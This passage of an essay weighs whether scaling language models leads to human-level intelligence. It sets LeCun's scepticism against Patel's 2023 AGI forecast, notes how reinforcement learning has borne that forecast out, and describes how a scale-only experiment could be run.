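This makes it hard to say which side the evidence favours. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, still called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. If he means models that only learn to predict text, the results don't contradict him, because the best systems now combine prediction with a lot of other training. If he means any system built around such a model, his claim implies that progress will stop short of human-level intelligence, even though these systems can now do well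 on tests that looked almost impossible a year earlier.

The optimists' claim is similarly ambiguous. In 2023 Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptics were right about language models and anything like them. His forecast therefore covered more than adding compute to an unchanged method. He thought much depended on whether models could learn from their own attempts at problems. The believer in his piece argued that this would become practical once models succeeded even one time in 100, because training could then reward the successes. Reinforcement learning has since worked in much this way, so the forecast looks better than it did in 2023.

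To test the effect of scale alone, researchers would have to train several models with one recipe, as the Delphi team did, and give them all the same harness and reasoning budget. The largest model would have to score well above zero on a test such as ARC-AGI-3, so probably only the biggest developers have the resources to run the experiment.
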